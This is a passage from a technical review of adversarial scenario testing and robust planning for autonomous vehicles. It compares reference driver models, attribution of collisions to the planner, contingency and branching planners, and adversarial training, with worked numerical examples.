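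They combined these with 32 ways another vehicle might interfere, based on its starting position and whether it speeds up, slows down or changes lane. This gave 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then altered the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and initial speed, ran each scenario, and kept those with the highest scores for the next round.

The score is a weighted sum of the ego vehicle's average distance to the other vehicle, its distance from the centre of its lane, and its angle to the lane. It has no realism term because the limits on the other vehicle's starting position and motion are meant to keep scenarios realistic. The smallest distance would be a better measure of a brief, well-timed attack than the average, since a half-second near-collision hardly affects the average over a long scenario.

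Kim and colleagues worked mostly by hand to reduce 520 hazardous behaviours to 15 root causes. They used Apollo's internal messages and the simulator's data to sort the behaviours into 156 groups, then traced the groups to their causes. A count of failures alone would not have shown how many defects the planner had.

### Testing the correction layer itself

Most of these tests say little about a separate correction layer:

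| Study | What drove the ego vehicle | When the adversary adapts | Separate correction layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The full Apollo system | Between runs | None, but the test includes Apollo's own braking and emergency stops |
| Geng and colleagues | Two end-to-end systems | Once, after the first run | None described |
| Wang and colleagues | Three controllers and a learned policy | Between runs | None described |
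| Pal and colleagues | Two diffusion planners | During the run | None described |

In the most informative case for corrections, an ego vehicle running Apollo approached a stopped car that it detected reliably only from about 20 m away. The configured maximum braking of 6 m/s² should have stopped it in about 6.5 m, which implies a speed of about 8.8 m/s. But the path optimiser, which favours a comfortable ride, prevented full braking, and the vehicle hit the car. To hit a car 20 m away at that initial speed, it must have braked at less than 2 m/s² on average. Its real correction authority was therefore less than a third of the configured value, and a calculation based on 6 m/s² would have wrongly predicted that the vehicle would stop in time.

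To test a correction layer properly, the tester should search for failures with the layer off, replay them with it on, and then search again with it on. The replay shows which attacks the layer stops, but not how safe the layer is, because those attacks were designed for a vehicle without it. In the cut-in, the attack found against the recording became harmless once the ego vehicle could brake, but a new search still found a collision.

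The tester can also use the third stage to measure improvements. If the delay in the cut-in falls from 1 s to 0.5 s, the best braking attack has to merge about 8.5 m ahead and brake at nearly 6 m/s², and its score drops from −8.4 to −12.5. The near-touching merge then scores best, so the tester has to exclude it to see the remaining attacks.

The collision term should also measure the harm being tested for. To find stalls, the tester can replace D with the time the ego vehicle spends standing still. To find secondary collisions, D has to include the vehicles behind the ego vehicle. KG-ASG's rule that supporting vehicles may not hit the ego vehicle makes failures easier to explain, but it also excludes any scenario in which the ego vehicle brakes for the main adversary and a supporting vehicle rear-ends it.

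### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure shows only that one algorithm, within its limits and the time available, didn't find one in this version of the software. In Kim and colleagues' nine-hour runs, random testing found four distinct faults, all within the first three hours, so someone watching might well have concluded that no more were left. The guided search found ten and was still finding new ones up to the seventh hour.

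Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute, can show some of what a search missed. Kim and colleagues' tests reached 83.6% of the functions they measured in Apollo's planner and 63.2% of the possible outcomes of its decisions. They never triggered the stage in which the vehicle creeps forward before a right turn at traffic lights, because the vehicle's settings always made it skip that stage, so the absence of failures there isn't evidence that the stage is safe. High coverage wouldn't prove safety either, since the same line of code can work for one merge and fail for another.

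In very small problems, a search that finds no failures can prove that none exist. In the cut-in, the smallest gap changes by at most 1 m for each metre of change in the merge gap, and by at most 9.4 m for each m/s² of change in braking. Suppose a tester tries every merge gap from 10 to 40 m in steps of 1 m, with every braking level from 0 to 8 m/s² in steps of 0.1 m/s². Any untested merge in this range leaves at most 0.97 m less room than the nearest tested one. If all 2,511 tests leave at least 1 m, no merge in the range causes a collision.

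This stops working once the adversary has more choices. If it can choose a new braking level at each of 20 moments, there are about 10³⁸ sequences to test. The proof also needs a known limit on how quickly the outcome can change, but a learned planner may react very differently to two almost identical situations.

For larger problems, testers can at least check the search by planting a fault. If they limit the correction layer's braking to 3 m/s², a car merging 14 m ahead should be able to cause a collision by braking at about 2.8 m/s², instead of the 5.1 m/s² needed without the limit. If the search misses this collision, its finding no failures in the real system is little evidence of safety. Finding the collision shows that the search can detect that kind of fault, but it could still miss a failure that involves two vehicles and precise timing.

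## Deciding which failures count against the planner

The number of collisions that a search finds is a poor measure of a planner, because a strong enough adversary can cause collisions that no planner could avoid, for example by merging less than a metre ahead. Two of the search methods that Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* produced about 410 collisions each. If we count only collisions that a careful driver could have avoided and in which the other car moved realistically throughout, one method has 352 and the other has 3.

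Three questions, in this order, sort the failures:

1. Was the adversary's motion physically possible?
2. Was it plausible for a road user?
3. Could a careful driver have avoided the collision?

### Possible and plausible motion

Xiao and colleagues count a time step as infeasible if the adversary's acceleration or braking exceeds 7 m/s², its sideways acceleration 3 m/s², or its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) 12.65 m/s³. Bezier-CAT, a rule-based method they tested, fails this test badly. Its adversaries reached 28.9 m/s² on average and turned at up to 10 radians per second, more than one and a half full rotations per second.

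Xiao and colleagues smooth the positions before computing jerk, because positions accurate to a centimetre and recorded every 0.1 s give an apparent jerk of around 20 m/s³ even for perfectly smooth driving.

A limit of 7 m/s² is too low for a hostile driver. The German regulation mentioned earlier allows for the car in front braking at 10 m/s², and this filter would discard that emergency stop as impossible. Testers studying hostile drivers should set the limit at the maximum braking that tyres and brakes can achieve.

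Plausibility is harder to define. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, describe a cut-in by the initial gap, the ego vehicle's speed, and the ratio of the two cars' speeds. A tester can use recorded traffic to estimate how common each combination is. A hostile driver won't keep to common combinations, so a better test in that case is whether a person could carry out the manoeuvre with what they can see and with ordinary errors of timing. Failures caused by manoeuvres that pass this test but are rare in recorded traffic belong on a separate list.

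An adversary who obeys every traffic rule passes both filters easily. The verdict then depends entirely on the reference driver.

### Four reference drivers

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires systems to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. UNECE, the UN body that publishes it, treats a collision as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" driver could prevent it, and offers two models of that driver. In June 2026, the UN adopted wider rules for driverless vehicles, which UN News (2026) says also require them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

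The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association developed one of the two models, often called the Japanese model. In this model, a car counts as cutting in once it strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The simulated driver then needs 0.4 s to perceive the risk and 0.75 s to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 s, and reaches a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 s.

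The other is the fuzzy safety model, which Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) propose in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. It predicts whether the other car is moving into the ego vehicle's path and, if so, grades the danger from 0 to 1 in two ways. The proactive grade, PFS, rises when the ego vehicle might be unable to stop if the other car braked hard. The critical grade, CFS, rises when a collision is imminent. After a delay of 0.75 s, the model brakes at

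b = 4 × PFS if CFS = 0, and b = 4 + 2 × CFS otherwise (in m/s²).

It therefore brakes gently at an early stage and never harder than 6 m/s².

The regulation also contains a simpler rule for cut-ins, equivalent to a driver who waits until the other car is 0.3 m inside the lane, takes 0.35 s to react, and brakes at 6 m/s². RSS can be used as a fourth reference driver that brakes once both of its safe distances are violated.

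These drivers can disagree. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, and a car in the next lane, travelling at a steady 14 m/s, moves into its lane at 1 m/s sideways. Both cars are 1.8 m wide and the lanes are 3.5 m wide. RSS has the response time and minimum braking used earlier, and sideways limits that make the sideways distance unsafe after 0.3 s. The last column gives the smallest gap from which each driver avoids a collision, measured when the other car starts to move across.

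| Reference driver | Starts braking after | Braking | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy safety model | 0.75 s | Builds up to 6 m/s² | 8.9 m |
| RSS | 0.8 s | 4 m/s² | 9.3 m |
| Simple rule in Regulation 157 | 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | 12.0 m |
| Japanese model | 1.53 s | Builds up to 7.6 m/s² | 13.2 m |

If the car starts its merge 11 m ahead and the planner hits it, the collision counts against the planner under the fuzzy model and RSS, but not under the other two. The driver in the Japanese model brakes hardest but still needs the most room, because that driver starts braking late. The RSS distance depends on the braking rate chosen, since 4 m/s² is only the minimum that the rules require. An RSS driver who braked at 8 m/s² would need 7.1 m of room.

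The models also disagree when tested on recorded traffic. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, took 362 cut-ins from German motorways and simulated each with ten different gaps. In these 3,620 runs, RSS had 266 collisions, the simple rule 349, the fuzzy model 387 and the Japanese model 538. The differences were much larger in another 4,820 runs, where the car ahead braked sharply. RSS had 6 collisions and the fuzzy model 15, but the Japanese model had 1,303 and the simple rule 2,202. As implemented there, the Japanese model and the simple rule ignore the other car's braking and so respond too late. Using either as the standard would excuse a planner for many of the collisions that an adversary can cause just by braking in front of it.

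### Are they careful drivers?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared the regulation's two models with human drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in, removed the human driver's braking, and let each model respond instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

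The Japanese model braked a median of 0.5 s later than the human driver and crashed in three events, all fast merges. The fuzzy model braked a median of 0.7 s earlier and never crashed, but in one event it braked for a car two lanes away. The human drivers were probably not unusually careful. Two-thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to careful ones.

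If the reference driver model reacts too late, the test misses planner failures that a careful person would have avoided. If it reacts too early, the test can count a crash against the planner that no careful person would have avoided, because the model had already slowed down for a small drift that people would ignore. Reacting too early is clearly the better error for a safety test, but it makes "avoidable under the fuzzy model" a stricter standard than "avoidable by a careful human".

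### CARS

Xiao and colleagues built their search method, CARS, around this third filter. It works in three stages.

First, CARS chooses the adversary. A classifier scores every nearby vehicle on 13 measurements, such as distance, closing speed and time to collision, and picks the one most likely to create a conflict. It repeats this ten times a second, and switches to another vehicle only if that vehicle scores highest for five steps in a row. CARS switched adversaries in between 12% and 16% of runs.

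CARS then generates the adversary's motion with a diffusion model. At each step, the model mixes eight distributions of actions, so it can represent quite different manoeuvres in the same traffic. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that the adversary approaches the ego vehicle and collides with it.

Finally, CARS replays each collision with the adversary's motion unchanged and a reference driver controlling the ego vehicle's speed along its original path. The collision is attributable to the planner if

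the planner collides and the reference driver does not.

Xiao and colleagues say their method is designed to find attributable collisions, but their published reward has no term for attribution. It rewards getting closer, closing in sideways and hitting the ego vehicle, and penalises delay. They seem to use the reference driver to judge collisions after the search rather than to guide it. The high attribution rates below may therefore come largely from the adversary's smooth, gradual approaches, which leave time to brake.

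These are the shares of collisions attributable to the planner under each reference driver, with the share of time steps in which the adversary's motion was infeasible:

| Method and traffic | Fuzzy model | Japanese model | RSS | Infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS, city streets (nuScenes) | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |
| CARS, Chinese motorways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 0.00% |
| CARS, German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 2.32% |
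| SafeSim, city streets | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT, city streets | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| STRIVE, city streets | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |

CARS produced 408 collisions on nuScenes. All three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of them, and none avoided another 2.2%. Whether the remaining 24% count against the planner depends on which reference driver the tester chooses, so testers should report those collisions separately and inspect them by hand.

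The comparison with STRIVE is convincing because both methods produced a similar number of collisions and the gap is very large. The comparison with SafeSim, another diffusion-based generator, is harder to judge. SafeSim's 44.8% is 13 collisions out of 29, which is compatible with a true rate of about 28% to 62%. All 13 included some infeasible motion, although 8 would pass if up to a tenth of the time steps could break the limits. The developers of CARS ran all these comparisons themselves.

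The systems under test were research planners, so the results are evidence about the search method and not about any commercial vehicle. The planners may also have been easy to defeat. Of the 362 collisions that the fuzzy model avoided on nuScenes, 129 required only comfortable braking and 26 required close to emergency braking. If a better planner avoided all but those 26, and still had the 46 collisions that the fuzzy model couldn't avoid, the attributable share would fall from 89% to 36%. A high share shows that a search produces useful failures, but it doesn't measure how safe the planner is.

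### What the replay leaves out

Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7% is a lower bound on the share of collisions that were avoidable. Any collision the fuzzy model avoids by braking is avoidable, and some that it fails to avoid may be avoidable in another way, such as by steering.

The argument is valid in principle, but the published replay formula weakens it. The replay takes the planner's original speed at each moment and subtracts the speed that the reference driver's braking has removed so far. If the planner was already braking at 4 m/s² and the reference driver brakes at 6 m/s², the replayed car slows at 10 m/s², which neither commanded. Some collisions may therefore look avoidable only because the replay counts both sets of braking. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

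Keeping the adversary's motion fixed is a bigger limitation when the other driver is hostile, because a hostile driver could adapt. The test shows only that a careful driver would have escaped this sequence of moves. Replaying old attacks against a new correction layer has the same limitation. To find out whether a careful driver would have escaped this adversary, the tester has to rerun the search with the reference driver in the car.

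All these reference drivers only brake, so a planner's failure can be excused even if steering would have prevented it. In the example above, all four drivers collide if the car starts its merge 8 m ahead. But if the lane on the other side is empty, an ego vehicle that waits 0.75 s and then accelerates sideways away from the car at 3 m/s² keeps about 0.8 m of clearance throughout. The lack of steering may partly explain the low figures on the roundabout, where conflicts often come from the side. Olleja and colleagues excluded near-crashes in which the human steered, so their comparison can't show how often steering would avoid a collision that the models don't.

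The replay also starts the reference driver at whatever speed the planner had chosen. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. With a delay of 0.75 s and braking of 6 m/s², the reference driver needs 26.5 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at 42 km/h, so the planner is excused. A driver who had slowed to 30 km/h beside the van would have stopped 3 m short. Mattas and colleagues criticise the regulation's original models for neglecting this kind of defensive driving. Their fuzzy model partly corrects this by braking earlier, but it still can't respond to a danger that hasn't appeared. A tester can instead start the reference driver several seconds before the conflict, but the adversary must then be able to react, because the two cars will no longer meet where they originally did.

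Finally, the rule applies only to collisions between the ego vehicle and the adversary. It doesn't cover cases where someone traps the ego vehicle in place, or where its sudden braking causes a crash between two other cars. For those failures, the tester has to ask whether a careful driver would have got moving again or braked less abruptly.

### Counting unavoidable collisions by severity

Discarding everything that fails the third filter would be a mistake because the filter is so uncertain. UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that its models of human drivers can't. Even when a collision really is unavoidable, the planner affects how bad it is.

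In the earlier example of a merge 11 m ahead, the reference driver in the regulation's simple rule can't avoid the other car but brakes enough to hit it at a relative speed of 3.5 m/s. A planner that never brakes hits it at 6 m/s, with about three times the energy. The attribution rule treats this planner the same as one that brakes as well as the reference driver.

There is a reasonable objection to counting these collisions. An adversary can produce as many of them as it likes, so their total mostly reflects the adversary's strength, and designers would have to answer for crashes they could do nothing about. Comparing the planner with the reference driver in the same encounter avoids most of this problem. A simple measure is

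excess severity = v_P² − v_R²,

where v_P and v_R are the relative speeds at which the planner and the reference driver hit the other car. It is zero for a planner that does as well as the reference driver, however many unavoidable collisions the adversary creates. In the example it is 36 − 12 = 24 m²/s².

Impact speed is an incomplete measure of harm, because the same speed does far more damage to a pedestrian than to someone in a car. The collisions that the individual reference drivers failed to avoid on nuScenes were all between vehicles, at average speeds of 5.1 to 6.0 m/s (18 to 22 km/h). Xiao and colleagues note that pedestrians and cyclists would need their own motion limits and responsibility rules, so a tester can't simply reuse the thresholds above for them.

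## Changing the planner when corrections are not enough

If a careful driver would have avoided the collision, either the correction layer or the plan needs to be repaired. To determine which, engineers can use the recording of the failure to compare when the hostile move became visible to the ego vehicle's sensors with the last moment when the correction layer, using its full authority, could have prevented the collision.

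- If the last chance came after the move was visible and the layer had time to respond, the layer should have worked, and its trigger or its software is at fault.
- If the last chance came after the move was visible but before the layer could respond, a faster layer would help.
- If the last chance came before the move was visible, no layer with the same authority could have helped, and the plan has to change.

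In the cut-in from the search example, a car merged 14 m ahead and braked at 5.1 m/s². The ego vehicle could brake at 6 m/s², and its last chance to avoid a collision by braking came 1.0 s after the other car started to brake. The layer's delay was also 1 s, so it only just failed. A delay of 0.9 s would have left a gap of almost 2 m, so the layer is the part to repair.

Even a correction layer with no delay could not have stopped the car in time for the pedestrian behind the van. The pedestrian appeared 15 m ahead, but braking from 50 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 16.1 m, so the car would have had to start braking 0.08 s before the pedestrian appeared. If the car passes the van at 30 km/h, it can start braking as late as 1.1 s after the pedestrian appears and still stop in time, which is long enough for an ordinary correction layer to act.

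A hostile road user can also choose when to reveal their intent. The tester should therefore apply the test to the latest move that would still cause the collision, which may come later than the recorded one. In the lane change, the driver behind can hold a steady speed until the ego vehicle no longer has room to drop back behind the lorry.

### Planning for two futures at once

A contingency plan has a shared first part and a separate continuation for each way the situation might develop. The planner chooses all of them together:

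minimise Σⱼ βⱼ J(u, vʲ), such that u followed by vʲ avoids a collision in future j, for every j.

Here *u* is what the ego vehicle does before it can tell which future it is in, vʲ is what it does afterwards in future *j*, *J* is the penalty for time and discomfort, and βⱼ is the weight given to future *j*. The planner only needs a first part that leaves a safe continuation in each future, so it doesn't have to find one trajectory that suits them all.

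Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s, 50 m before a junction where a car is waiting to enter from a side road. The driver will probably wait, but might pull out and block the lane. The ego vehicle can respond after 1 s and brake at up to 6 m/s². (The figures are illustrative.)

| Plan | If the car waits | If the car pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 m/s and correct later | No delay | Ego vehicle hits it at 6.3 m/s |
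| Brake at 4 m/s² to a stop in either case | Needless stop | Ego vehicle stops in time |
| Brake at 0.9 m/s² for 1 s, then decide | About 0.04 s lost | Ego vehicle just stops in time |

In the last plan, the ego vehicle brakes so gently during the first second that passengers would barely notice. By then it has slowed to 19.1 m/s and has 30.4 m left, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop. The weights hardly matter here, because the plan must avoid a collision in both futures, however unlikely the second one is.

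The contingency plan assumes that everything becomes clear after one second, but a hostile driver can wait longer. After that second, the ego vehicle is 1.6 s from the junction. It can carry on if the other car needs clearly more than 1.6 s to get into the lane. If the other car could block the lane almost at once, the ego vehicle has to brake at about 6 m/s² to keep the option of stopping for another second. A contingency plan therefore avoids hard braking only when the other driver will soon have to choose or will soon be unable to do any harm.

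### Letting an adversary choose the branches

Somebody also has to decide which futures get a branch. Fors, Olofsson and Frisk (2022), in *Resilient Branching MPC for Multi-Vehicle Traffic Scenarios Using Adversarial Disturbance Sequences*, let the planner work this out as it drives. (MPC stands for model predictive control, a form of replanning.) The planner takes its own previous plan and searches, for each nearby vehicle, for a sequence of moves that would make that plan fail. It picks the sequence with the lowest value of

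time at which the plan fails − 0.25 × time at which the vehicle first departs from its forecast.

An attack that starts immediately and ruins the plan at 2.0 s scores 2.0. One that starts at 1.5 s and ruins the plan at 2.3 s scores 1.925. The planner prepares for the later attack because its score is lower, and that attack leaves only 0.8 s to react.

Each vehicle adds at most one branch. With a horizon of 25 steps and four other vehicles, the tree has at most 121 nodes. If the tree instead gave just one vehicle two choices at every step, it would end in about 34 million futures. The planner can also keep only the most dangerous branches. The normal forecast starts with a weight of 1 and each hostile branch with 0.5, and the planner then scales the weights to add up to 1. If there is only one hostile branch, it gets a third of the total weight. That share is a tuning choice, not an estimate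 of how many drivers are hostile.

To avoid extreme caution, Fors and colleagues assume that other drivers have no ill intent. They mean that another driver may make the worst sequence of moves against the ego vehicle's old plan, but does not then respond to the new one. In the left-right game, this means the ego vehicle always moves second. The assumption therefore excludes a driver who watches the ego vehicle start its escape and then blocks it. Each branch also contains only one misbehaving vehicle, so the planner has no branch for the lorry ahead and the car behind misbehaving at the same time.

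In a simulated merge, a car on the main road accelerated at 3 m/s² while the ego vehicle was trying to get in front of it. A standard controller with a constant-speed forecast had no feasible plan left after 1.8 s and crashed. The branching planner had held back slightly and kept a plan for merging behind the car, which it then used. Fors and colleagues also ran 100 random motorway drives at each of three traffic densities, and counted those without a collision:

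| Traffic density | Standard controller | Learned driving policy | Branching planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 times normal | 90 | 90 | 99 |
| Double | 66 | 63 | 85 |

The gains in dense traffic are too large to be chance. But the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and a lane-changing rule designed to spare others from braking, so the table shows how well the planner copes with poor forecasts, not with hostile drivers. Fors and colleagues also lowered the acceleration the planner allowed for in other cars, from 3 m/s² in the merge to 1 m/s² on the motorway, because otherwise it tended not to overtake in dense traffic. The driver in the lane change, who accelerates at 2 m/s², would have exceeded that limit.

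### Drivers who are dangerous for a few seconds

A different way to limit caution is to assume that bad driving doesn't last. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, model defensive driving as a game with two phases. At first, the planner imagines that the other drivers are trying to get as close to the ego vehicle as possible, as a stand-in for being distracted. After a time T_adv they return to normal and start keeping their distance again. The cost that the planner attributes to each of the other drivers is therefore

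J = ∫ (hostile cost) dt from 0 to T_adv + ∫ (normal cost) dt from T_adv to the end of the plan.

The planner solves for a feedback equilibrium, so the imagined drivers respond to the ego vehicle, unlike those in the branching planner. A longer hostile first phase makes the plan more defensive. In one example, an oncoming car may swerve into the ego vehicle's lane. Without a hostile phase, the ego vehicle stays almost on its line and relies on the other driver to avoid a collision, but with a hostile phase of 5 s, it moves outwards early.

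The small move outwards is enough only because it delays any possible collision until after T_adv, when the imagined driver no longer wants one. A real hostile driver has no such deadline. The ego vehicle restarts the adversarial phase each time it replans, which helps, but a plan that keeps it safe from a hostile driver for five seconds can still end in a position from which it can't avoid a collision in the next five. To rule that out, the plan would have to end in a safe set.

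Chiu and colleagues suggest choosing the longest hostile phase that changes the plan only slightly. This sets the level of protection by how much caution the designer will tolerate, but it should depend on how long drivers stay distracted. They report planned trajectories for two traffic scenes, but no collision rates or tests against drivers who depart from the model. Solving the game took up to half a second for two cars and up to three quarters of a second for two cars and a pedestrian. At 20 m/s, a car travels 10 to 15 m in that time.

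### Mixing normal and hostile forecasts

A planner that picks from a list of candidate trajectories can keep its structure and simply score them against worse forecasts. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, did this to PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that did so well in ordinary closed-loop tests. A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic supplies the normal forecasts. For the hostile ones, the planner nudges the same model towards motion that would bring another road user close to the candidate trajectory. The score of a candidate is then

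(1 − w) × average cost under normal forecasts + w × average cost under hostile forecasts.

Zhao and Soatto set *w* to 0.8, with two normal and eight hostile forecasts for each candidate. Their main test has two kinds of jaywalker. One runs into the road, so the car has to slow down. The other walks slowly, so the car should speed up a little and pass first. If it slows down for the walker, the two arrive at the same place together, with too little time left to stop. These are the scores out of 100:

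| What the planner scores against | Runner | Slow walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-speed forecast | 53.3 | 82.8 | 68.1 |
| Average of normal forecasts | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.6 |
| Worst of the normal forecasts | 91.9 | 49.0 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of normal and hostile forecasts | 74.2 | 100.0 | 87.1 |

The slow-walker result is the clearest evidence here that caution can itself cause collisions. Preparing only for the worst forecast halved the score in that case. Using only hostile forecasts was worse still, averaging 62.1, below the plain constant-speed planner.

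But the mixture does better on average because the average weights the two jaywalkers equally. Against the runner, the worst-case planner is almost 18 points better, so anyone mainly worried about people running into the road would prefer it. The pedestrians also followed scripts and didn't react to the car. A pedestrian who wanted to cause trouble could start slowly and then run once the car had sped up.

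The amount of computation grows with the number of candidates, since each needs its own hostile forecasts. The original PDM-Closed has 15 candidates, so eight forecasts for each would mean 120 forecasts in every planning cycle.

### Sampling failures while driving

The planner can also search for its own likely failures while driving. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) trained a model to generate sensor errors that would lead to a collision at a four-way junction. At each step, the planner draws 200 sets of errors from this model, simulates each one, and keeps the 40 simulations in which the cars come closest. It then chooses the actions that keep the ego vehicle as far as possible from every position of the other car in those 40.

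In 130,000 simulated crossings, collisions fell from 29 with the Intelligent Driver Model to 11 with the new planner. The new planner didn't reduce collisions by waiting longer, although this test would hardly have revealed longer waits because about 86% of runs with either planner failed to reach the destination in the time allowed.

The adversarial cases in this study come from unlucky sensor readings. The other car follows the Intelligent Driver Model with slightly varied settings, and the sampler includes no drivers who are trying to crash. The same idea would apply to hostile driving, but two of its limits would then matter more.

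One limit is a loss of variety. The original model needed 25 s to generate 1,000 samples on a powerful graphics processor, so the researchers trained a faster copy that needs 0.28 s. For an oncoming car, a measure of how well the samples cover the range of possible failures fell from 0.90 with the original to 0.20 with the copy. The faster copy therefore concentrates on a few typical failures, and a hostile driver could use one of the others.

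The other limit is that the sampler works only while the cars are fairly far from the junction. Closer in, when a hostile driver would act, the planner reuses its last batch of failures and takes the most cautious action they suggest.

### Keeping the car moving

All of these methods can leave the ego vehicle waiting forever for a driver who never commits. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025) deal with this in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* by adding a layer responsible for long-term goals. They mention a car that avoids every collision but misses its motorway exit because it never forces its way into the right-hand lane, and warehouse robots that keep giving way to each other.

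The upper layer solves a game in advance on a map of discrete situations, such as which robot is in which area. The solution is a set of rules rather than a single strategy. The rules forbid some actions, allow some only a finite number of times, and require the robot not to postpone others forever. Any behaviour that follows the rules reaches the goal, so the lower layer can choose among the permitted actions as events unfold. It estimates what the other agent intends, plans a continuation for each possible intention, and weights each plan by how likely that intention seems.

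The guarantee is that the ego agent reaches its goal if the others behave as assumed. In the study's running example, a robot has to enter an area that another robot occupies, and the assumption is that the other robot leaves when asked. A person standing in front of a robotaxi breaks this kind of assumption. The guarantee would prevent two cooperative cars from blocking each other, but it does not cover the passengers of a trapped car. A hostile driver can also exploit the estimate of intentions by behaving like a harmless one until the ego vehicle is confident enough to go.

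### Training against an adversary

A learned planner can acquire defensive habits in training, so that it needs no extra branches or forecasts on the road. Adversarial training treats this as a max-min problem, in which the planner tries to do as well as possible against an adversary that tries to make it do badly. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, write it essentially as

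max over π of min over α and A of E[U(π, α, A)], subject to |A| ≤ K and D(π, π₀) ≤ ε.

π is the planner, α the way attackers drive, and *A* the set of vehicles that attack. *U* rewards progress and penalises collisions and leaving the road. The first constraint is an attack budget: at most *K* vehicles may attack, and *K* is two in their experiments. The second keeps the planner's behaviour close to that of the original planner, π₀.

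Their method, Adversarial World Modeling, uses the planner's own model of traffic to generate the adversary. This "world model" has learned from recordings how other vehicles usually move. Nie and colleagues add a label to each vehicle, either "background" or "attacker". When every vehicle is labeled "background", the model produces ordinary traffic. They then train the model to generate the movements of vehicles labeled "attacker".

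The model also learns which vehicles should attack:

1. Simulate the scene with ordinary traffic, and shortlist vehicles that come close, block the way or cut in, with penalties for impossible motion.
2. Choose the most promising attacker from the shortlist.
3. Choose the best partner for it.
4. Predict whether the partner would make the attack any worse for the planner, and leave it out if not.

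Training two attackers requires a way to measure how much each one contributes. Suppose, for illustration, that the planner's utility is 0.9 with no attackers, 0.7 if only car A attacks, 0.9 if only car B does, and 0.4 if both do. B does no damage alone, but when both are attacking, switching B back to background traffic raises the utility from 0.4 to 0.7, so B gets a credit of 0.3. By the same calculation, A gets 0.5. Each attacker's reward combines this individual credit with the damage that the two do together. The adversary can thus learn that one car makes another's braking dangerous just by staying in the next lane.

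Once the adversary is trained, Nie and colleagues freeze it and train the planner. They compare the planner with the original one under the same attack:

regret = U(original planner) − U(new planner).

If an attack is unavoidable, both planners do badly and the regret is about zero. If the original planner would have coped but the new one doesn't, the regret is large, and training gives that attack more weight. Weighting attacks by raw utility would instead emphasize hopeless situations, from which a planner can learn little except to be timid. However, an avoidable collision that both planners suffer also has a regret of zero, so it gets no extra weight.

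The emphasis on the worst attacks was essential to the improvement. On a set of difficult scenes with replayed traffic, the original planner, Plan-R1, scored 77.45 and the retrained one scored 80.05. When Nie and colleagues trained the planner against the average attack instead, it scored 76.80, slightly worse than the original.

Limiting how much the planner could change also helped. Without the terms that preserve normal driving, the score on difficult scenes was about the same (80.20), but the score on randomly chosen scenes with reactive traffic fell from 90.71 to 88.60, below the original planner's 90.04.

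### What the retrained planner gained and lost

Nie and colleagues let their adversary control the traffic around seven planners in the difficult scenes. The mean score fell from 70.24 to 67.46, and every planner did worse. If the retrained planner is excluded, the mean falls by about the same amount, from 69.0 to 66.3.

This mild adversary mostly slowed the planners down, and the collision score improved for two of them. It is mild partly by design, because Nie and colleagues wanted realistic attacks that a planner can learn from. In their comparison, more aggressive search methods caused more disruption but produced less realistic motion.

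These are the scores of the planner before and after retraining, where higher is better in every column:

| Planner and traffic | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, normal traffic | 75.86 | 89.15 | 87.93 |
| Original, adversarial traffic | 71.71 | 88.24 | 82.83 |
| Retrained, normal traffic | 77.67 | 93.38 | 83.60 |
| Retrained, adversarial traffic | 74.53 | 91.54 | 79.07 |

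The retrained planner scores higher than the original in both normal and adversarial traffic, and attacks lower its score by 3.1 points instead of 4.2. It leads by 2.8 points under attack, but it already leads by 1.8 in normal traffic. Most of the improvement therefore comes from better driving in difficult scenes generally, and only about a point is specific to the attacks.

As the last column shows, the retrained planner makes barely more progress in normal traffic than the original made under attack. It collides less partly because it drives more cautiously, despite a constraint meant to prevent over-caution. Whether the extra caution is worth the lost progress depends on the adversary. It protects against someone who cuts in and brakes, but it helps someone who wants to make the car wait.

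Retraining requires computing beforehand but adds little or no computing time on the road, because the planner keeps its design and only its parameters change. Among the compared methods that use an adversary, training the adversary first and the planner second took the least computing. Training both at once took 2.35 times as much, and one of the three runs failed.

### Alternating training and self-play

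CAT, the 2023 method whose attacks worked much better on a replayed path than on a car that could react, belongs to an older approach called closed-loop adversarial training. Nie and colleagues describe such methods as alternating between generating dangerous scenarios and updating the planner. The advantage is that the attacks can adapt as the planner changes, whereas Adversarial World Modeling goes through its two stages only once. The disadvantage, according to Nie and colleagues, is that the computation needed to run a physical simulator often limits these methods to around 500 scenarios. A planner trained on so few can learn to handle those particular scenarios without learning to drive defensively.

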